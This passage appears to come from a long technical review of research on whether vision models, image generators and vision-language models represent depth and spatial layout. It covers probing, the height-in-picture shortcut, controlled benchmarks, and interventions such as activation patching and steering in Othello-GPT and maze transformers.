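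Chen and colleagues then shifted the depth map of each test picture by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first three denoising steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted map, leaving the prompt and the starting noise unchanged. Across 1,855 new pictures, the median error relative to the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. Shifting the main object in the same way gave a median overlap of 0.69 with its intended new position, compared with 0.46 without the change, so the activations that the probe reads affect the picture's layout.

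Moving a depth map across the picture doesn't test whether the generator represents how far apart things are in depth. In a few other examples, Chen and colleagues added an object and increased its depth, and it appeared to move further away. But to respect perspective, they had also shrunk its outline in the altered map, which could explain why it looked smaller in the picture.

The depth labels are also a problem because they are estimates by MiDaS, a network that uses only the picture. If MiDaS relies on a surface cue, a probe that reproduces its estimates may depend on the same cue. The reference layouts in Huang and colleagues' study have a similar limitation because they come from a version of VGGT, although it received more frames than the probe did.

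### What an untrained network can already provide

Chen and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights, to check how much their results depended on what the model had learned. The best depth error was 0.95, about twice that of the trained network, and the best overlap was 0.30, compared with 0.85 after training. This untrained-network baseline estimates how much a probe can get from the input and the network's architecture alone.

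In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love gave object-recognition networks views from many positions in a virtual room. Linear probes on the activations could predict the viewer's location, heading and distance to the nearest wall. Some units in the networks resembled place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Probes could also recover spatial information surprisingly well from untrained networks with random weights.

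Random weights still turn different images into different activations, so a probe trained on enough views of a room can learn which activations go with which places. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the walls had distinctive features that simple visual filters might have been able to detect. Another objected that a linear probe with access to so many units can be expected to find the position, so its success is weak evidence.

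Luo, Mok and Love offer their result as a null hypothesis for claims about spatial cells in the brain. The second reviewer replied that researchers need to compare such a baseline quantitatively with the real data, not just show that it exists. Chen and colleagues made that comparison for Stable Diffusion and found a large gap between the trained network and its untrained copy. But a network that had learned only that lower parts of a picture are usually nearer could also beat its untrained copy. The comparison measures what training adds, which may be geometry or a better use of surface cues.

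### Cameras outside the probe's training range

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) tested newer generators and other vision models after removing an important cue, the position of objects in the frame. Each computer-generated scene contained a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved, Ding adjusted its aim and zoom to keep the centres of the spheres on the same two pixels. Ding then used a linear probe to predict the horizontal direction from which the camera viewed the spheres, based only on the activations at the spheres.

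For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network on measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. On new camera paths within the range used for training, its average error was 2.4 degrees, while the probes of the eight vision models had errors of 2.1 to 6.5 degrees. The probes' accuracy within this range was therefore not evidence that the models contained anything beyond a few image measurements.

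Outside that range, the error from the measurements rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. The error from seven of the eight models was only 6 to 8 degrees, including 8 for CLIP, which had done badly on depth. Stable Diffusion 3 had an error of 22 degrees. The test resembles holding out whole continents when probing place names, but here most of the probes succeeded.

In PixArt-α, a generator that Ding studied in more detail, the difference between the two spheres' activations followed the viewing direction around a circle. Changing this difference during generation altered the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture, but the viewpoint moved by at most 7 degrees when Ding tried to rotate it by 90 or 180. Chen and colleagues had moved objects in Stable Diffusion, but they adjusted activations across the whole picture. Ding changed only those at the spheres, whereas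 evidence of the viewpoint also appears in the floor and background.

Success outside the training range also depended on the objects. It disappeared in PixArt-α and DINOv2 when Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, or with cubes aligned with the pair. The visible surfaces of these shapes indicate the viewing direction, but they also change with the camera's height, so a probe that relies on them can go wrong at unfamiliar heights. With scanned household objects in realistic lighting, no model had a code for viewing direction that worked across scenes. Probes fitted to a single scene were accurate to within a few degrees for camera positions in the training range but failed outside it.

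## Which do vision models follow when picture cues contradict depth?

Researchers can tell whether a vision model follows a rule such as "floor pixels are close" only by testing the model on pictures where the rule is wrong. The most studied cue is an object's height in the picture, which usually increases with the object's distance.

### Why farther objects appear higher

Suppose a camera is H metres above a flat floor and points horizontally. A spot on the floor at depth Z then appears

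y = f · H / Z

pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. With H = 1.5 and f = 1,000, a spot 2 metres away appears 750 pixels below the horizon, one 4 metres away 375 pixels below, and one 10 metres away 150 pixels below. More distant spots are closer to the horizon and therefore higher in the picture.

This rule only works for objects on the floor. An object on a surface b metres above the floor appears f · (H − b) / Z pixels below the horizon. A vase on a 1-metre shelf 2 metres away is 250 pixels below the horizon. It appears higher in the picture than a toy on the floor 4 metres away, even though the vase is nearer. For ceiling lamps the rule reverses, and farther ones appear lower.

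### Pasting cars into street scenes

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates the depth of every pixel in a photograph. Its training pictures came from KITTI, a collection of street scenes taken by a camera fixed to a car. On a flat road, such a network could calculate the distance Z to another car from the car's vertical position in the picture, using the formula above. It could also use the car's apparent size s and true size S, since Z = f · S / s.

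Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into empty places on the road, at one to three times their original distance. In one set of pictures, the car's height in the picture and its size both changed with distance, as they would in reality. In the other two sets, only the height or only the size changed. MonoDepth's estimates were close to the correct distance when both changed. When only the height changed, they were slightly too large and varied more. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same.

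A network that averaged the cues from a car's size and its height in the picture would have underestimated the distance when the car moved up without shrinking, because the car would look too big to be far away. MonoDepth overestimated the distance, so it was not simply averaging the cues.

Judging distance from an object's height in the picture requires knowing where the horizon is, and the horizon moves when the camera tilts. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated tilting by cropping the pictures higher or lower. The horizon in MonoDepth's depth maps moved only about 71% as far as it did in the pictures, and the network's distance estimates for obstacles changed with the tilt. The network had therefore learned something about the geometry of the road, but relied partly on the camera angle in its training pictures.

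The study covered one network and one dataset, but *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that illusions of depth also consistently mislead current single-image methods.

### What a height rule scores on photographs

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so researchers can ask them directly which of two objects is closer. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the depth questions of two existing benchmarks by whether the farther object was higher in the picture (cue-consistent) or lower (cue-conflicting). They called a question ambiguous if the objects' vertical positions differed by less than 5% of the image height.

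In EmbSpatial-Bench, which consists of indoor scenes, 80.9% of the 1,206 depth questions were cue-consistent, 10.7% cue-conflicting and 8.4% ambiguous. A rule that always picks the higher object as the farther one, and guesses when the heights are similar, would therefore score

80.9% + 8.4% / 2 ≈ 85%

without any information about depth except height. The questions actually offer four objects to choose from, so this calculation treats each as a comparison between two, as the sorting does.

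For the other benchmark, CV-Bench-3D, the same calculation gives about 75%, because 28.7% of its questions are ambiguous. *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the bottom edges of the boxes around the objects instead of their centres, and chose the object with the lower edge as closer. This rule did better, answering 85.3% of the depth questions correctly. The formula requires the point where an object touches the floor, and the bottom edge is a better guide to that point than the centre.

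Every model that Min and colleagues tested did worse on the cue-conflicting questions. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest, correctly answered 73% of the cue-consistent questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and 42% of the cue-conflicting ones.

A gap like this is weaker evidence of a bad shortcut than it seems. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at the CV-Bench-3D questions for which the height rule gives a clear answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers matched the rule on 84.9% of them, the same share on which the rule was correct. They conclude that the model uses the cue but doesn't overuse it.

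If those two percentages are equal, the model makes as many errors on cue-consistent questions as on cue-conflicting ones. There are about 5.6 times as many cue-consistent questions, so its error rate on the conflicting ones is about 5.6 times as high. Someone who saw depth only roughly but knew what photographs are usually like would show the same pattern. The conflicting questions might also be harder for other reasons, such as smaller differences in depth. To separate these explanations, researchers need pictures in which height and depth are unrelated and everything else is equal.

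### Moving objects around a tunnel wall

Min and colleagues built such pictures with SpatialTunnel, a computer-generated corridor with a square cross-section, seen from one end. Two objects sit on its inner surfaces at fixed depths, each at any of 16 positions around the cross-section, including the floor, walls and ceiling. Moving an object from the floor to the ceiling changes its height in the picture but not its depth.

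The 16 × 16 combinations, with 12 random choices of shape, colour, size and lighting for each, gave 3,072 images. For every image, the model answered four yes-or-no questions, which asked of each object whether it was closer than the other and whether it was farther. Two of the correct answers were "yes" and two "no", so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The farther object was always physically larger, which might affect the overall score, but this was true of both cue-consistent and cue-conflicting images.

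The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with EmbSpatial-Bench results where available. RoboRefer is a small model trained on more than 20 million spatial questions, partly with depth images.

| Model | EmbSpatial, consistent | EmbSpatial, conflicting | Tunnel, consistent | Tunnel, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 71.8 | 43.4 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 51.0 | 41.9 |
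| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 65.3 | 34.2 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2, default | – | – | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | – | – | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | – | – | 90.5 | 93.3 |

A simple calculation helps to interpret the tunnel scores. Suppose a model follows the true depth on a share p of the questions, follows height on a share q, and guesses on the rest. Its two scores are then

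consistent = p + q + (1 − p − q) / 2

conflicting = p + (1 − p − q) / 2

so q is the difference between the scores, and p is their sum minus 1. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this gives 31% for height and about zero for depth. For GPT-5.2 in its default configuration, it gives 12% for height and 23% for depth, and with reasoning turned on, 6% and 90%. A real model may weigh both cues on every question instead of switching between them, but the calculation shows that two models with similar gaps can differ greatly in how much they know about depth.

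Qwen3-VL-235B had a gap of 5 points in the tunnel but 32 on EmbSpatial-Bench. The conflicting photographs may be harder for reasons unrelated to height. Alternatively, the model may rely on height when other evidence of depth is weak, which would happen less often in a bare tunnel with two plain shapes and strong perspective lines.

### Do "above" and "far" point the same way?

Min and colleagues also looked for the height rule in the models' activations. They asked each question twice with the objects swapped, as in "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?" The image stays the same but the correct answer reverses. They then subtracted one activation from the other at the last token of the question, which removes what the two share and leaves a difference vector for the relation.

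They averaged these vectors separately for "above", "below", "far" and "close", and combined the averages into an index of how much the vertical and depth directions overlap:

index = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

Opposite relations had nearly opposite vectors. If they are exactly opposite, all four terms contribute the same amount and the index is the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far", which is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. NVILA's index was 0.54, an angle of about 57 degrees, and the other small models also had positive values. Min and colleagues call this overlap between the vertical and depth directions vertical-distance entanglement. The left and right vectors were nearly perpendicular to both directions.

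The photographs could produce such an overlap even in a model that keeps the two directions apart. Suppose a model encodes height and depth in perpendicular directions with equal strength, and its activation reflects both relations whichever one the question is about. If the farther object is higher in 81% of the depth pairs and lower in 11%, the average "far" vector has a depth component of 1 and a height component of 0.81 − 0.11 = 0.70. Its cosine with a pure "above" vector is

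0.70 / √(1 + 0.70²) ≈ 0.57

which is close to NVILA's value. The index would be more informative on images with equal numbers of cue-consistent and cue-conflicting pairs.

The index also ranks the models poorly. Molmo had a lower index than RoboRefer (0.28 against 0.36) but got only 35% of the conflicting EmbSpatial questions right, while RoboRefer got 60%. In Qwen3-VL-235B, the index varied between 0.3 and 0.7 across the upper layers, although the model had little trouble in the tunnel.

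A second measure, coherence, predicted robustness better. It is the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors for one axis, after reversing those for the opposite relation. If every far-close pair moves the activation in the same direction, depth coherence is 1. Depth had the lowest coherence of the three axes in every model, at 0.04 to 0.08 in the three original small models and 0.18 in RoboRefer. Depth coherence in the tunnel correlated with accuracy on conflicting questions, at 0.76 for EmbSpatial and 0.80 for CV-Bench-3D.

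The two measurements come from different images, so the correlation isn't an accident of one dataset. But most of the models were variants of the same three, so they are not independent cases. A model that is better at judging depth will also usually do better on conflicting questions, whether or not it uses height as a shortcut, so the correlation is better evidence of depth ability than of not relying on height.

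### More training on spatial questions

Those variants are Molmo, NVILA and Qwen2.5-VL trained further on a mixture of five spatial datasets. The table gives their tunnel scores as percentages, first for cue-consistent images and then for cue-conflicting images.

| Additional training examples | Molmo-7B | NVILA-Lite-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 / 43 | 51 / 42 | 65 / 34 |
| 80,000 | 50 / 50 | 55 / 36 | 61 / 39 |
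| 400,000 | 69 / 31 | 97 / 61 | 58 / 42 |
| 800,000 | 77 / 32 | 98 / 73 | 61 / 41 |
| 2 million | 80 / 67 | 100 / 96 | 68 / 34 |

NVILA and Molmo went through a stage in which the accuracy gap grew between questions where height and depth agreed and questions where they conflicted. After 400,000 examples, NVILA was nearly perfect when the two agreed but still got 39% of the questions wrong when they conflicted. Most of this gap closed with 2 million examples. Qwen2.5-VL learned almost nothing about depth at any stage.

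Min and colleagues say in their summary that the bias intensifies as the training data grow. On EmbSpatial-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL's gap did grow, from 22 to 37 points, but Molmo's and NVILA's gaps ended slightly smaller than they started. The result also depends on the scoring method. NVILA's tunnel gap fell from 9 to 4 points during training in the table, which counts answers as right or wrong, but rose from 3 to 13 when Min and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

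The same training made two of the models, Molmo and NVILA, more dependent on object size. In another version of the tunnel, Min and colleagues kept the depths fixed while they enlarged the farther object and shrank the nearer one. After 2 million examples, Molmo assigned an average probability of 0.89 to the right answer when the farther object was smallest and 0.64 when it was largest. Before the training, these values were 0.61 and 0.55. NVILA changed similarly. RoboRefer was nearly as accurate as NVILA overall but far less sensitive to size, with values of 0.80 and 0.74.

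So training that weakens one shortcut can strengthen another, and a benchmark that varies only height would miss this. RoboRefer shows that a 2-billion-parameter model can avoid most of both effects, but its training differed in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible.

### Wrong answers from models with the right depth order

MonoDepth ignored size, but vision-language models are affected by both size and height. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) compared the two cues in eleven models, using rendered rooms with two simple objects. When both cues agreed with depth, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.4% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% when the closer object was smaller and the heights were equal, and to 42.8% when the closer object was higher and the sizes were equal. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored only 7.4% when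 height conflicted with depth, close to the 0% expected from judging by height alone.

Height had a greater effect than size in eight of the eleven models. It is also the more reliable cue in real photographs. Among the pairs Zou and Marttinen examined, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of those with a clear height difference, and the larger object was closer in 58.1% of those with a clear size difference.

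They then trained a linear probe to predict which object was closer from the difference between the two objects' activations. They fitted it on scenes in which neither height nor size was related to depth, so it couldn't learn either rule. On the height conflicts, the probe was right 99.0% of the time, although the model answered only 42.8% correctly.

That gap may partly reflect a third surface cue. The rendered rooms contained fog that thickened with distance, and the light came from the camera, so a probe could have judged depth partly from how pale or dim each object was. In real photographs with height conflicts, the gap was much smaller, with the probe getting 82.6% right and the model 75.0%. When Zou and Marttinen replaced these photographs with a grey image, the probe's accuracy fell to 40.3%, so it did depend on the picture.

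Pushing the activations of the two objects in opposite directions, to strengthen the signal that the probe reads, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the rendered height conflicts from 42.8% to 71.4%. Pushing them in random directions had no such effect. The same intervention raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%, and on real photographs it raised Qwen's score by less than 6 points.

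Cui and colleagues intervened on the height cue instead. An image encoder attaches a position code to each patch, and they reversed the vertical part of this code in Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing the pixels. This changed 51% of the depth answers that had followed the height rule, but only 17% of those that had gone against it. Scrambling the rows at random had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs an intact height code to use the cue, but it does not show that reversing the code reverses the model's depth judgments. The pattern did not recur on EmbSpatial-Bench.

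### Balancing the cues in photographs

Zou and Marttinen's rooms and SpatialTunnel control the cues well but look nothing like ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues tried to get similar control with real and realistic images in 3DCueBench, which they published in October 2026. It has 800 questions from ten datasets. Half are about which of two objects is closer to the camera, and half are about which is closer to a third object.

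The surface cue for distance between objects is how close they are in the picture, rather than their height. A lamp can appear right next to an armchair but stand several metres behind it. For each kind of question, simple rules based on positions in the picture favour the right answer in only half of the items, so a model that follows them would score 50%.

Yang and colleagues also controlled the difficulty, which they measured as

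g = |d_a − d_b| / max(d_a, d_b)

where d_a and d_b are the two distances to compare. For objects 2.24 and 3.01 metres away, g is 0.26. The benchmark has equal numbers of questions in four ranges of g, with the two kinds of cue balanced in each. Cue-conflicting items are therefore no longer harder just because the distances are more similar. In CV-Bench-3D, by comparison, no question has a g below 0.16.

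They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite:

| Model | Question | Cue-consistent | Cue-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Depth from the camera | 86.2% | 69.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | Depth from the camera | 92.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Distance between objects | 93.4% | 35.7% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | Distance between objects | 92.0% | 37.0% |

Both models scored well below chance on the conflicting distance questions. When the differences in distance were smallest, accuracy on these questions fell to 30% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Seed. By the same calculation as for the tunnel, the models followed closeness in the picture on 55 to 58% of the distance questions and the true distance on about 29%. On the depth questions, they mostly followed depth, and picture cues influenced them much less.

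The models may have taken this cue from the text of the questions rather than from the picture. Each question identifies the objects by a short description and the coordinates of a point in the image. When Yang and colleagues gave the questions to two Qwen models without any image, the models chose the object with the closer coordinates on at least 99.6% of the distance questions. GPT-5.5 and Seed could also have made some of their errors by comparing the coordinates in the text. Marking the objects in the image instead of giving their coordinates would help show how much of the effect is visual.

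### Generating a depth map before answering

Yang and colleagues also trained their own model, GeoUG, which can generate images as well as text. It drafts an answer, then decides whether to generate a depth map in metres. If it does, a tool uses the map to measure the relevant distances, and GeoUG then confirms or changes its draft.

GeoUG scored 90.8% on 3DCueBench and generated a depth map for 67.4% of the questions. The scoring is stricter here than in the table, because an item counts only if the model answers correctly with the options in both orders. When GeoUG had to answer without a depth map, it scored 75.4%. Always generating a map raised the score by 23 points in the two hardest ranges of g, where the distances were most similar, but by only 5 points in the easiest.

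GeoUG answered 346 of the 400 distance questions correctly (86.5%). Yang and colleagues don't split this score by cue, but at most 200 of the correct answers were to cue-consistent questions, so GeoUG must have answered at least 146 of the 200 conflicting ones correctly. That minimum is 73%, about twice the scores of GPT-5.5 and Seed.

Most of this advantage could come from measuring distances explicitly. Depth Anything 3, a specialist depth network, scored 90.9% with the same measuring procedure and no language model. But supplying its measurements as text to Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised that model's score only from 48.6% to 54.4%, so a model must also be able to use them. Explicit depth can also mislead, as in one example where GeoUG's draft was correct, but the generated map showed the wrong chair as closer and GeoUG changed its answer.

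GPT-5.5's scores are for a version from April 2026, so they don't establish what the newest models can do. Such scores can change quickly. In the tunnel, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 61% to 95%. But tunnel scores are a poor predictor of success on photographs. Qwen3-VL-235B did well in the tunnel but failed most of the conflicting questions about photographs. The most informative scores for newer models would be those on the conflicting distance questions in 3DCueBench, with and without reasoning, and with the coordinates removed from the text.

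## Does the model use the spatial structure found inside it?

In Zou and Marttinen's rendered rooms, a probe could usually identify the closer object even when the model answered wrongly. Interventions can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. For example, editing the representation of depth inside Stable Diffusion shifted objects in the picture. But an intervention can also change the output for other reasons, such as by damaging the network or directly making one particular word more likely, and these are difficult to rule out.

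### Three ways to change an activation

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a photograph of a dog to the left of a cat and its mirror image.
2. Run the network on the mirror image and save the activation at one layer and one token.
3. Run the network on the original photograph, but replace the activation at that layer and token with the saved one.
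4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the answer with the original answer.

If the answer changes from "left" to "right", it depends on something in the replaced activation.

Steering adds a direction to the activation instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here v could be the average difference between activations for "right" and activations for "left", and α sets the strength.

A third method starts from a probe that reads the layout. The researcher adjusts the activation in small steps until the probe reports the desired layout:

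h ← h − η · ∂L/∂h

where L measures the gap between the probe's prediction and the desired one, and η is the step size.

A large enough edit in any direction will disturb a network, so the usual control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. But random edits rarely erase the information in question, as in Ransome's experiment on the grid. Suppose a set of questions has two possible answers, each correct half the time, and an edit only erases the objects' locations. The model must then guess or give the same answer every time, and either way about half of its answers change. On such questions, only a change in well over half of the answers shows that the edit has reversed the relation between the objects.

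Researchers also need to check that an edit leaves unrelated outputs unchanged. For example, changing a cup's position in a model's internal representation shouldn't change the model's answer about the cup's colour. The best evidence that a model uses the spatial structure is that edits change its spatial outputs to match the new layout, do so more often than the controls do, and leave other outputs unchanged.

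### Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT

The best-known early example uses the board game Othello, in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The network received only the names of squares, such as "E3", not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A nonlinear probe predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained copy of the network.

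Li and colleagues then picked one square and adjusted the activation at the latest move until the probe's prediction for that square changed. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier moves and can restore the original board. Finally, they took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it.

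When scored against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also takes the place of a legal one, so 0.12 errors amount to about one wrong move in 17 cases. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network could not have been recalling games from its training data.

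The baseline was no edit, normally a weak control. That matters less here because changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, often in different parts of the board, and a random disturbance would hardly ever produce the correct list of legal moves.

Linear probes had performed poorly when the labels were "black" and "white". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the probes reached 99.6% accuracy when the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player. Adding the corresponding directions to the activations reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 without step-by-step adjustment.

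Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors. They suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves, so showing that it uses the board doesn't show that it always needs it.

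Yuan and Søgaard (2025) compared seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the two matched after mapping. Cosine similarities ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, which they consider stronger evidence than the earlier probes. But they did not intervene on the activations, and they compared versions trained on only 20,000 games. On the randomly generated games, these versions still chose an illegal move 27 to 38% of the time. The activations could match because all the models received the same move lists, whether or not the models used a board to choose legal moves.

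### Adding a connection to a maze

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* describes a similar test on an explicitly spatial layout. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write the route between two given cells in a small maze. Each maze was given as an adjacency list, with a semicolon after each connection. The mazes contained no loops, so each had only one correct route.

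In the first layer, some attention heads gathered the names of the two connected cells at the semicolon that followed them. Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the activations after this layer. They identified the features that mattered for a particular connection by training decision trees to predict, from the features at each semicolon, whether that connection was present.

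To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample of mazes, and to remove one, they set the feature to zero. They made the change at every semicolon, converted the features back into activations and ran the remaining layers to generate a route. Converting the activations to features and back without an edit did not change the network's behaviour. An edit counted as successful if the network then produced the correct route for the altered maze.

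Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection exists than on the absence of such signs. Removal may also have worked less well because the names of the two cells remain in the input, where later layers can still use them.

Spies and colleagues studied two networks that stored connections differently. One, nicknamed Terry, had a single feature for each connection, while the other, Stan, combined a feature for the specific connection with a general one for semicolons. They think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed, because a single probe direction would have changed both features. An intervention can therefore fail because the researcher edited the wrong thing, even if the network uses the layout.

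Adding a connection directly to Stan's activations worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan could not solve mazes whose lists were longer than those in its training data. All attempts to remove a connection failed, but those tests began with lists that were already too long for Stan.

These features may only record the statements in the input, but a complete record of a maze's open connections specifies which locations are adjacent. The network also has to combine many connections to find a route, so editing one connection can change steps elsewhere in the route. The features don't encode distance. Researchers have found a different kind of code in a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes, one that represents position and direction.

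### Steering towards "above" and "behind"

Othello-GPT and the maze networks each learned a single task. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for spatial structure in an ordinary language model, Llama-3.2-3B. They gave it short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes on the activation just before the full stop. A linear probe identified the relation almost perfectly. When they reduced the probe's directions to three principal components, those for opposite relations pointed opposite ways.

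They also tested whether the directions combine as they would in space. If they do, the average vector for a diagonal relation, such as above and to the right, should be close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". The two differed by an average of 6 degrees in the reduced space, but by 67 degrees in the full activations. The description of a diagonal relation contains both direction words, so vectors that only recorded the words might add up in the same way, and this test cannot distinguish geometry from wording.

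For the intervention, Tehenan and colleagues added one of the directions at the last token, just before the model replied, and asked it where the object was. They counted a success if the reply contained the intended word. With 100 cases per relation, steering succeeded in 74.3% of cases overall:

| Intended relation | Success |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
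| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens. This can't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word and has by far the lowest score. Their main results also don't include a comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how often steering along one would have produced the same words.

A bigger problem is that steering at the last token can promote a word without moving anything. A language model chooses its next word by giving each word w a score, roughly

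s_w = u_w · h

where h is the final activation at the last token and u_w is a set of weights for that word. If the later layers pass the added direction on unchanged, steering raises the score by α(u_w · v). Suppose "left" leads "above" by 3 points, and each unit of α raises "above" by half a point more than "left". Any α greater than 6 then makes the model reply "above", whatever the description says about the cup. The same mechanism would fail for "behind" if the chosen direction had little effect on that word's score.

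### Moving one object among several

A stronger test relies on an object having only one position at a time. If an edit really moves the object, its relations to all the other objects must fit the new position, and the relations among the others must stay the same.

In this example, a cup, a plate, a jug and a bowl are in a row from left to right. One edit is meant to move the cup to a position between the jug and the bowl. The table compares it with an edit that only makes the model more likely to answer "right".

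| Question | Before the edit | Cup moved | "Right" promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the cup relative to the plate? | left | right | right |
| Where is the plate relative to the cup? | right | left | right |
| Where is the cup relative to the bowl? | left | left | right |
| Where is the plate relative to the jug? | left | left | right |

The four objects give 12 questions of this kind, counting both orders of each pair. Moving the cup should reverse four of the answers and leave the other eight unchanged. A model that always answered "right" would get six of the 12 correct, but it would score 100% if the researcher asked only where the cup was relative to the plate.

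Distances make the test even stricter. With ten objects in a plane, the two coordinates of one object's new position determine its distances to the other nine. An edit that gets all nine distances right is very unlikely to have worked by promoting individual answers. Othello-GPT passes a test of this type, in which changing one disc affects several moves at once.

### Location codes on object words

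In vision-language models, researchers have steered the activations at the objects' names, which come well before the answer. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, first used patching to find the location information. They ran a model on a photograph and its mirror image, with a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", and swapped some of the activations between the two runs. Swapping those at the image patches changed the answer when done in early layers, and swapping those at the text tokens changed it when done in later ones. Swapping those at the object words alone changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that the model attaches an object's location to its name and then works out the answer from the text.

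To isolate the location, Kang and colleagues placed computer-generated objects at each of the 16 positions in a 4-by-4 grid and asked "Is there a...?" with the object's name. If φ(o, i, j) is the activation at the name of object o when the object is at position (i, j), and φ̄(o) is the average over all positions, they computed

Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)]

Subtracting the object's average removes most of what identifies it, and averaging over many objects removes what remains specific to each one. The result is called a spatial ID.

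They then changed the spatial IDs on object words in questions about real photographs. Across 11 models, edits designed to reverse the answer did so in a median of 64.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for noise of the same size. The median is not far above the 50% that erasing the locations could produce, so erasure could still explain the results for some of the models.

The best evidence that these edits do more than promote a particular word comes from other types of question. When Kang and colleagues shifted an object's ID away from the other object, the model became more likely to answer "far" and less likely to answer "near". When they shifted it to a position between two other objects, the model became more likely to say it was between them. The same set of location codes therefore affects answers that use different words. But they measured these effects separately, and did not check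 whether a single edit changed all of an object's relations consistently.

The models' ordinary mistakes also suggest that they use this structure. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B answered wrongly, the locations that Kang and colleagues read from the object words tended to be wrong too.

A spatial ID describes a position in the picture, which may differ from the position in the scene. The two agree for left and right as the viewer sees them, but an object's height in the picture is only a surface cue to its depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, IDs that differed only in height also changed the answers to questions about "in front" and "behind". The paper pairs "above" with "front" in one place and with "behind" in another, so the direction of this link is unclear. Either way, the model's answers about depth depend partly on a code for height, which shows that a successful intervention can reveal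 a model's use of a surface cue.

### Where the location comes from

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) traced the location information back to the image. A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model. In one experiment, the researchers showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. They replaced the activations for the left and right squares with those from a second image, choosing its colours so that only the information about order would change.

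Patching the squares alone did not reliably change the answer. When Cui and colleagues also patched the strips of background in line with the squares, the model switched to the colour on the other side. The encoder had spread information about each square's position into the background around it. A researcher who edited only the squares might have concluded that the model didn't use the encoder's information about order. Ding's failure to rotate the viewpoint in PixArt-α by editing only the spheres may have a similar cause.

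The language model can partly make up for missing spatial information. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's activation with one from an image showing only that square, in the centre, and replaced the background activations with those from an empty image. Accuracy dropped but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Patching just the squares now did change the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20, so the language model had apparently worked out the order itself.

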